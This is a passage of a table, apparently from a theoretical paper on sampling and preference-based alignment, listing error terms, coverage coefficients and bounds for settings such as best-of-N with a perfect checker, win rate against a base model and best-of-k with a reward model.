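| Right-or-wrong answers with a perfect checker, $N$ draws | none | $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ | $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ |
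| Win rate against the base model | $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ | $E_M$ for every $M$ | smallest value of $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + E_M$ |
| General preferences, duality gap | $\varepsilon_P$ | $C_{\text{uni}}$ | $C_{\text{uni}}\,\varepsilon_P$ |
| Best of $k$ submitted answers, unique best response | $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ | $C = C_\infty$ | $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2/k}$ |
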